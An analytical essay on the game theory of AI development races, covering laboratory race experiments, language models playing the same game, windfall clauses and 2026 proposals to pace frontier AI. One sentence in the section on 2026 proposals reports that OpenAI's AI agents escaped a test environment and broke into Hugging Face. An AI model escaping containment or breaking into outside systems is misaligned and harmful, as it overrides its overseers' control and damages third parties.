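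The danger of a mutual race reduces fear but leaves racing dominant. At the third step, racing is still weakly dominant, since greed is 0 and fear is 1, although the paper says it is no longer the dominant strategy. The game becomes a stag hunt only at the last step, which depends on the added benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war.

They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to follow. Models of races that unfold over time can represent that effect, but a game in which each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, cannot.

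Their doubts about the prize also give a reason to raise the loser's payoff, S, which their table leaves at 0, because losing should be less terrible if winning brings less dominance. If S rises to 1.5 in the final row, fear falls to −0.5 and restraint becomes dominant. This requires a state to prefer losing to a rival that races alone over racing against that rival. Such a preference is plausible only if the winner could do little harm to the loser and a contested race would be considerably more dangerous than an uncontested one.

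## A laboratory race in which the winner can lose everything

The race models described so far predict what a calculating state would do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did when pairs played such a race for small sums of money.

Each participant ran one of two companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. The company with more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split it.

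The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out the prize and everything it had earned in the rounds. Its chance of a setback was the share of its choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner that chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. Tied companies each faced their own risk. A company that lost the race faced no such risk and kept its earnings from the rounds. Unlike in the experiments on shared thresholds, one player's Unsafe choices could not cause a disaster that reduced the other's earnings.

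### From single rounds to the whole race

In each round, the companies divide a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company pays 1 for its precautions.

| | The other plays Safe | The other plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | R = 1 | S = 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | T = 2.4 | P = 2 |

Greed and fear are both 1.4, so Unsafe is dominant in any single round. The round is a Deadlock game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe companies earn more than two Safe ones (P > R). Neither company has reason to regret mutual defection until the prize and the setback are counted.

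Over nine rounds, two companies that always play Safe get 50 + 9 = 59 each. Two that always play Unsafe get 50 + 18 = 68 each, before allowing for setbacks. Mutual safety is therefore better once the maximum risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13 per cent. In the next table, "always Safe" and "always Unsafe" are the only two choices for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear | Game |
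|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 50.4 | 55.8 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | −10.4 | 21.8 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | −46.8 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between 13 and 51 per cent, but none of the three treatments falls in that range. Always playing Safe becomes dominant only when the maximum risk is above 92 per cent.

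Companies can also switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which makes mutual safety much more fragile than it appears in the table. If a company facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent plays Unsafe in one of nine rounds against a rival that always plays Safe, it wins by half a step with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 110.4 = 99.4 instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last choice, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent, every equilibrium among the four strategies has both companies playing Unsafe throughout. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to open with Safe and then copy. A company that does this against an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and loses the race, but its average payoff is 16.6, compared with 6.8 if it played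 Unsafe from the start. This equilibrium would also fail if the list of strategies included playing Unsafe only in round 5. The race might end before the rival could respond, and a company that switched to this strategy would gain about 2 on average.

### The evolutionary models behind the game

The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which simulates a population of developers who tend to imitate whoever earns more. An Unsafe developer works s times as fast as a Safe one and collects the prize sooner. When the prize is large and can be won soon, developers earn more if all are Safe than if all are Unsafe, provided the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour tends to spread only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone and argue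 that regulation is useful there. They argue that it could do harm below that range, where fast development is better for everyone.

Safe is not dominant even when the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent. When only the prize matters, a Safe developer gets nothing against an Unsafe one, so Unsafe is the better reply to Unsafe unless a setback is certain. The game is a stag hunt once the risk passes 67 per cent, and above 78 per cent Safe is the better choice against a rival equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe.

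The round payoffs in the experiment match a simpler version of the model in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). The paper lets safe developers give up some of their own speed to punish unsafe developers by slowing them down, or to reward other safe developers by speeding them up. Punishment can hold back useful innovation, a problem that rewards avoid. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the developers on networks and finds much less unsafe play when a few of them have far more connections than the rest.

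### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onwards. Each p-value below is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Question | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a 90% maximum risk deter more than 60%? | Unsafe in 56.4% and 55.8% of choices | Planned test, no difference (p = 0.84) |
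| Do people who avoid risk in gambles play Safe more? | No clear link | Planned test, no effect |
| Does a 10% maximum risk deter less? | Unsafe in 64.0% of choices | Treatment added later, p = 0.049 against each of the others |
| Do people copy their rival? | A rival's Unsafe choice more than doubled the odds of playing Unsafe next | Exploratory, p below 0.001 |
| Do people who fall behind take more risks? | One step further behind raised the odds by about a third, if both had just played Safe | Exploratory, p = 0.048 or 0.11, depending on the model |

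The comparison with the 10 per cent treatment is weaker than its p-value suggests. The test treats the two people in a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. The difference is not significant in regressions that allow for the pairing, even those that don't control for the history of the race. The researchers also recruited the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment.

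The effect in the paper's title is also uncertain. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated relationship reverses, and players further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. When all situations are combined in one estimate, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Unsafe choices also create leads, so cautious and reckless players end up in different positions regardless of how they react to falling behind.

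Copying the rival has better support. It fits what people do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but the link is weaker (p = 0.057) in the mixed-effects model that the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as causal.

People responded far less to the maximum risk than the theory predicts. When players strongly imitate success, the evolutionary version of the game produces Unsafe play about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels. The version that best fits the data assumes frequent random changes of strategy and only weak imitation of success. Participants may not have worked out how much a 90 per cent maximum changed the game, or a £2 prize may have given them little reason to.

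### Language models in the same race

The following month, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* on seven language models that played the same game, with copies of one model running both companies. The models were two GPT models from OpenAI, three Gemini models from Google and two Claude models from Anthropic, most of them from their makers' smaller, cheaper lines.

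Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54 per cent. The rates were lower for Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and GPT-5-nano (17 per cent), and higher for the Gemini models (73 to 83 per cent). The next table gives the rates over whole races for the five models with published figures at each risk level.

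| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People (after round 1) | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, playing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The sentence in the prompt describing the company's executive could matter more than the payoffs. Changing it from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way.

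Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race followed one of two. This difference is less surprising given that the human sample contains hundreds of people and each model's sample is one system playing repeatedly. One person who played 30 races might look just as uniform.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. The comprehension test covered only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent.

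### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 per cent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 per cent. Neither rate rose or fell steadily with group size, and each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races. Pham and colleagues don't attribute the differences to group size, because the payoffs and the length of the prompt changed with it.

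A bigger group changes the payoffs greatly because more companies share a market still worth 4 in each round, while precautions still cost each Safe company 1. With five Safe companies, each loses 0.2 a round. The table applies the study's formulas to companies that play the same way throughout a nine-round race.

| Companies | Each gets if all play Safe | Mutual safety is better above a maximum risk of | Playing Unsafe alone stops paying above |
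|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.0 | 13% | 51% |
| 3 | 36.3 | 20% | 69% |
| 4 | 25.0 | 26% | 78% |
| 5 | 18.2 | 33% | 83% |

At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, adding a third company turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because each company's share of the prize under mutual safety falls from a half to a third, while a lone Unsafe company still takes it all. Han and colleagues also found that extra developers enlarge the dilemma zone. The two GPT models' choices at 60 per cent don't follow this prediction closely, since both played Unsafe slightly less often with five companies than with four.

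### Splitting the prize more evenly

Neither experiment varied how much the winner gets, although in theory the winner's advantage is a main cause of racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attributes 44 to 65 per cent of the extra risk from a race between laboratories to the contest for the prize. One can calculate the effect of a more even split in the two-company game from the payoff formulas, but no participant has played that version.

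Suppose the loser receives L of the 100 units and the winner receives the rest. The loser's share is safe from setbacks, like its other earnings. If m is the maximum risk and each company plays the same way throughout, then over nine rounds

greed = (1 − m)(121.6 − L) − 59

fear = 68(1 − m) − 5.4 − L.

| Maximum risk | Greed and fear at 100:0 | At 75:25 | At 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.4 and 55.8 | 27.9 and 30.8 | 5.4 and 5.8 |
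| 60% | −10.4 and 21.8 | −20.4 and −3.2 | −30.4 and −28.2 |
| 90% | −46.8 and 1.4 | −49.3 and −23.6 | −51.8 and −48.6 |

At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, giving the loser just over 21.8 makes always playing Safe dominant over always playing Unsafe. At 10 per cent, even an equal split does not, because playing Unsafe throughout against a Safe rival earns an extra 12.6 from the rounds, while a one-in-ten chance of losing 71.6 lowers the expected payoff by only about 7.2.

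If companies can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, the prize has to be split much more evenly. A company that plays Unsafe just once against a rival that always plays Safe still wins by half a step and takes the winner's share. In a nine-round race, this is unprofitable only if the loser gets at least 47 units when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, or 45 when it is 90 per cent. Dividing the prize in proportion to the steps each company took would work better. One Unsafe choice would then raise a company's share only from 50 to 51.4, too little to justify the risk at either level.

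No division of the prize makes Safe dominant in every round, because a company that loses the race cannot suffer a setback. If its rival always plays Unsafe, a company can play Safe once, stay half a step behind and earn 1.4 extra from each of its eight Unsafe rounds at no risk. Removing that incentive would require a payment of more than 1.4 for every Safe round, or a setback risk that also applied to losers with enough prize money at stake.

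## Sharing the winner's gains through a windfall clause

The fraction of the prize that the winner must share to make pausing the dominant strategy depends on how much racing raises a player's chance of winning, how much racing costs, and who receives the shared money.

### How small the gap has to be

Suppose two equally matched companies each choose whether to race or pause. As in the two-state model, one of them wins even if both pause. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Racing costs a company 12 in expected safety losses and raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points, whatever its rival does. The gain from racing is therefore

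0.3 × (winner's payoff − loser's payoff) − 12.

When the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs is 100, racing gains 18 over pausing and is dominant. Pausing becomes dominant once the gap falls below 40. To bring it that low, the winner must hand more than 30 to the loser, since each unit handed over narrows the gap by 2. If the winner gives to outsiders instead, it must give away more than 60, because each unit narrows the gap by only 1.

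| What the winner does | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 100 | 68 | 50 | 38 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Gives 35 to the loser | 47 | 50 | 38 | 41 | −3 | −3 |
| Gives 65 to outsiders | 16 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 7 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Greed and fear are equal in every row. If racing alone raises one company's chance from 50 to 80 per cent, it lowers the other's to 20 per cent, and the other gets the same 30 points back by racing too. Narrowing the gap between winner and loser therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game, with no stag hunt in between.

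Both kinds of sharing make pausing dominant. If the winner pays the loser and both pause, each company expects 50, compared with 38 in a race with no sharing. If the winner pays outsiders instead, each expects only 17.5, so two companies that cared only about their own profits would agree to the first arrangement and refuse the second.

### Tournaments and contests

Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen studied a similar problem inside firms in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). In their model, workers compete for a promotion, and how hard they work depends on the difference between the winner's and the loser's pay. Raising both salaries by the same amount does not change their effort. When luck has more influence on the result, workers put in less effort because it does less to improve their chances.

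Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) describes contests in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of everything the players spend. With two equal players and a prize gap of G, each spends G/4 in equilibrium, which is 25 when the gap is 100 and 10 when it is 40. Spending falls in proportion to the gap and reaches zero only when the gap disappears. The companies' contest has a sharp threshold at 40 because the companies have only two choices. If they could cut corners by degrees, a smaller gap might reduce corner-cutting without ending it.

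Laboratory results broadly support the theory. In *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (1987), Bull, Schotter and Weigelt found that average effort came close to the predicted level, although individual choices varied widely. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011), Harbring and Irlenbusch let participants damage each other's work as well as do their own. Larger gaps between prizes increased both effort and sabotage. When participants could talk to the person who set the prizes, agreeing on a flat prize structure helped curb sabotage.

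People also compete for reasons other than money. Sheremeta's review *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013) finds that participants usually spend well above the predicted amount, perhaps because they enjoy winning. Some even pay for a chance to win a prize worth nothing. If the leaders of AI companies also enjoy winning, the winner would have to share more than a calculation based on profits suggests.

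### Five ways to encourage cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, gives a broader list of changes that could help. It treats responsible development as cooperation and underinvestment in safety as defection, and names five factors that favour cooperation. Four of them correspond to the payoffs in a two-player game.

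| Factor | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each player thinks the other is more likely to cooperate | No change in greed or fear |
| Shared upside | R rises | Less greed |
| Low exposure | S rises | Less fear |
| Low advantage | T falls | Less greed |
| Shared downside | P falls | Less fear |

Shared upside and low exposure are easy to confuse because both can involve sharing benefits. A joint research programme that pays off only if both companies act responsibly raises R, but it does not help a company that acts responsibly alone. Raising S protects that company. In the companies' contest, a payment from winner to loser lowers T and raises S, so it reduces both greed and fear.

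Askell and colleagues also explain how ordinary law can help. Fines and liability for accidents make unsafe development less profitable, which lowers T and P. In the example, raising the cost of racing from 12 to more than 30 would make pausing dominant without any sharing. But they doubt that existing incentives are strong enough for AI, because customers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on third parties.

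The prize gap may also be smaller than people assume. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that these advantages sometimes outweigh those of being first, and say their analysis covers more pessimistic cases.

### What the Windfall Clause would require

The best-known proposal for sharing the gains from AI is the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set it out in *The Windfall Clause*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. They designed it mainly to help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality and smooth the transition to a very different economy, not to stop a race.

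Companies would sign the clause voluntarily, before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall. The amount each owed would depend on its annual pre-tax profits as a share of world output. The report offers its rates as an illustration.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
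| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2 per cent of world output would give away about a tenth of them. In the report's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company that had ever reached the third band. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output.

The money would go to organisations called distributors, which would sign the contract with the company and spend the money or pass it on. The report leaves their design open, but suggests they should work globally, use the money effectively, answer to the public and keep the companies' support. Cash payments to everyone are one option, although some health programmes may do more good for the same money.

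American law normally requires directors to act in their company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars could meet this requirement, because courts should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company makes it. If a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, that cost would be about $649 million at a 10 per cent discount rate. For comparison, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave about $414 million, adjusted for inflation. In return for the promise, the company could gain goodwill, attract employees and reduce the risk of harsher regulation.

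To make the promise binding, the contract could give the distributors duties of their own, such as setting up charitable programmes. American courts also often enforce a promise to a charity even if the donor receives nothing in return. Small payments in the second band would be evidence that the company meant to be bound.

The legal argument is strongest while a windfall looks unlikely. A company that expects to win soon also expects the clause to cost it much more, so its directors have less reason to sign and would find the promise harder to defend. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore regard the project as urgent.

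### Would the clause stop a race?

The illustrative rates are too low to make pausing dominant in the companies' contest. If the prize of 100 represents profits of 2 per cent of world output, the winner gives away about 10 and the gap falls to about 90. A company still gains about 15 by racing. Even a company that earned all of world output would owe only 47 per cent of its profits, which would leave a gap of 53, well above 40.

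Higher rates would help, but the money would still go mostly to people other than the loser. The fur seal convention, by contrast, paid the countries that would otherwise have hunted at sea. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the same proposal, suggests that sharing benefits across borders could reduce hostile competition between countries. This is more plausible for states than for companies, because a rival state's citizens would receive some of the money. China has about 17 per cent of the world's population and the United States about 4 per cent. If an American victory were worth 100 to the United States and the distributors paid everyone in the world equally, the United States would have to give away about 53, rather than 60, to bring the gap between the two countries below 40.

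Some of the winner's advantage may be military or political power rather than money. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares profits but leaves control of the technology with the company. If power accounts for 40 or more of the prize of 100, giving all the money to outsiders cannot make pausing dominant. Direct payments to the loser can make pausing dominant when power accounts for more than that, but they also fail once it accounts for 70.

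A clause that only one company signs could make matters worse. When one of the two companies promises to give away 65 if it wins, pausing becomes its dominant strategy, but its rival still gains 18 by racing. This leaves the more responsible company with only a 20 per cent chance of winning. Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed, a concern that O'Keefe and colleagues call valid. They suggest paying the distributors in shares instead of cash, so that a signatory could still offer new investors a prior claim on its profits.

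### A more optimistic model

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model and reach a more favourable conclusion. In that model, enmity measures how bad it is to lose. Under the clause, the winner donates a share of its prize, and every company places some value on the good the donation does, whoever makes it. The donation therefore narrows the gap between winning and losing.

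If companies promise the whole prize before they know who is ahead, the gap disappears and they all choose full safety in equilibrium. Each company then gets the value it places on the donation, whoever wins. It will agree to the promise only if that value exceeds its expected payoff from an ordinary race. The table applies the paper's formulas to three races in which companies learn one another's capabilities before choosing how safe to be. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and a lower µ makes the race closer.

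| Companies | µ | Enmity | Risk of disaster without the clause | Value a company must place on the donated prize, compared with keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 23% | More than 58% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | More than 17% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% | More than 3% |

The more dangerous the race, the more willing companies are to sign the clause, because they expect to gain less from competing. This depends on companies caring about the donations, since one that values only its own profits never gains by giving everything away.

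To get companies to sign together, Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins. As with a crowdfunding pledge that carries no bonus, this condition protects the companies that sign, but it is still an equilibrium for every company to refuse.

Full safety is not a dominant strategy in this model either, even when the winner gives everything away. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival has 0.5. If the rival chooses a safety level of 0.3, a fully safe leader loses, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 30 per cent. If the leader instead cuts its safety to just under 0.6, it wins and raises that chance to almost 60 per cent. Equal prizes remove the selfish reason to reduce safety, but a responsible company may still do so to keep a more reckless one from winning.

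Bova and colleagues also consider whether companies would want to withdraw once they knew who was ahead. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 without a clause, and values donated money half as much as its own. Promising two-thirds of the prize leads it to choose full safety and raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.67. They conclude that companies would rarely want to leave. However, a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety without the clause only loses money by staying in. Their calculation also doesn't cover what happens once the winner has to pay.

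### Making the winner pay

As with any promised payment, the winner has a reason not to pay once the race is over. The AI safety researcher Jan Leike points out in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a company with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for one year. That figure assumes a clause that takes nearly all of the profits. Under the illustrative rates, such a company would owe about $2.8 trillion in a world economy of $85 trillion, roughly its size in 2020, which would still give it a strong incentive to fight the clause in court.

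The company could also break the contract and pay damages. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post by a law student, argues that this would probably cost less than paying in full. If a court measured the distributors' loss by what the promise was worth at signing, the damages might be closer to $649 million than to $488 billion a year. The contract could specify how to calculate the damages, but according to the post, English courts might strike out such a term as a penalty.

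O'Keefe and colleagues address several forms of avoidance:

- **Moving profits to another company.** The clause could bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries.
- **Paying the profits to shareholders first.** The law generally allows dividends only from what remains after a company accounts for its debts, which should include money owed under the clause.
- **Selling the AI system to a company that has not signed.** The sale price would count as profit. The seller would therefore gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the system was worth to the seller.

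The reply about sales is weaker if a company sells the system before anyone can prove its value. More fundamentally, a company with that much wealth and advanced AI might be able to outmatch or corrupt the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving distributors an ownership stake, paying their legal fees and letting them use any AI that would help the company in court, but they concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

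An ownership stake is probably the most useful of these. Players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can put money in escrow before they choose, but a company cannot deposit a windfall it has not yet earned. It can issue shares in advance, or bonds that convert to shares when profits pass a threshold, so the distributors would not rely entirely on a later payment.

### Weaker incentives to innovate

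Critics also worry that companies will invest less in useful research if they must give away part of the proceeds. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the clause applies only at very unlikely levels of profit and always leaves the company at least half of each additional dollar. They add that more innovation is not always better when the public bears many of the risks.

These replies are reasonable for a clause meant to reduce inequality, but they expose a conflict with the aim of stopping a race. The clause preserves most of the incentive to innovate because the winner keeps most of the prize. A clause strong enough to make pausing dominant would have to remove much of the reason to win. It might also discourage useful work, unless it rewarded safe progress separately.

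### Proposals and adoption

No major AI developer appears to have signed a binding windfall clause. *FHI Report*, the post that announced the proposal, described plans to continue the discussion with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group.

OpenAI already had a related arrangement, which limited its first outside investors' returns to 100 times their investment. It abandoned these limits in a reorganisation in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Built to Benefit Everyone* (2025), the charitable foundation that controls the company received about 26 per cent of its shares, and will receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If outsiders received 26 per cent of the prize in the companies' contest, the gap would be 74 and a company would still gain about 10 by racing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence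 of Technology* (2026) that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. These pledges do not bind the company or its other investors.

Rivals could narrow the gap more efficiently by exchanging shares. If each of the two companies owned more than 30 per cent of the other, the loser would receive enough to make pausing dominant, and neither would have to give money to outsiders. Competition law is a serious obstacle. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that even a public fund with large stakes in several AI companies could attract antitrust scrutiny, and rivals that own shares in each other have a reason to keep prices high.

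Governments could instead tax the winner, which would not depend on companies volunteering. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the Windfall Clause as a middle-ground approach and reports concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few laboratories make enormous profits. A national tax would also mostly benefit the winner's own country, so it would do little to reassure a rival state.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, considers states sharing computing power and other resources, and access to AI systems, as well as financial proceeds. Sharing resources or access could reduce a military or political gap that cash leaves in place, but it could also help a rival catch up and make the race closer.

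*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a model based on the international body that built the first global communications satellite network. Member countries invested in Intelsat and received votes in proportion to their stakes. A similar AI project would give each member part of the gains, no matter which country's researchers succeeded. But the precedent is less encouraging for sharing between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat during the Cold War and helped set up a competing network, Intersputnik.

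## Agreements to pace AI development and what makes them credible

A windfall clause would change what the winner of an AI race receives. In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began to argue for slowing the race itself, through common standards, laws and an agreement with China. Each party to such an agreement may still gain by speeding up while the others slow down. The agreement is credible only if the others can notice this in time and respond.

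### What companies and governments proposed in 2026

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

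A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the obstacle to slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. In September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

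Anthropic's Dario Amodei then proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first, to which he committed his company, is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The others are coordination among companies in democratic countries and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

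Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The first official reactions were hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

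Later that month, the United States and China took smaller steps, agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

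*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block models it considered unsafe. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which may lengthen (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, have had employee-like access since mid-October (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo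 dei modelli e chiede una legge*).

| Measure | Inspection | Penalty for going too fast | Payment for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Asks for tools to be developed | None | None |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments | Embedded evaluators | None announced | None |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | None that a court could enforce | None |
| US–China dialogue | None yet, only incident reports | None | None |
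| Amodei's proposed law | Audits and embedded evaluators | Government could block a model | None |

Unlike the fur seal and ozone treaties, none of these measures pays anyone for restraint, and only the proposed law contains a real sanction. Punto Informatico suggests that the new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control.

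Amodei also expects rivals to follow because good safety practices attract employees and customers, which leads other companies to copy them. He calls this effect a "race to the top". This benefit works like a reward for cooperating, and would make restraint dominant if it exceeded both greed and fear. Nothing suggests that it is that large at present. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that the company calling for a slower race is winning it.

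### A race in which firms can slow down

The Roussel model treats the race as a single choice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other, and ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once the leading firm passes it, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the leader moves further past the threshold. Even during a pause, the existing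 system remains unsafe until the threshold catches up.

A firm with the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance only as it rises. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races, while the leader decides whether and when to slow down and let the other catch up. Amodei, by contrast, hopes to gain time without giving up a commercial advantage or the American lead.

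A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races, and a racing rival reduces them at rate β. The example below treats the paper's unit of time as ten years, which makes α 20 per cent a year, β 10 per cent and the discount rate on future profits 30 per cent. Safety advances at half of full speed. Profits therefore grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race and 5 per cent if both pace.

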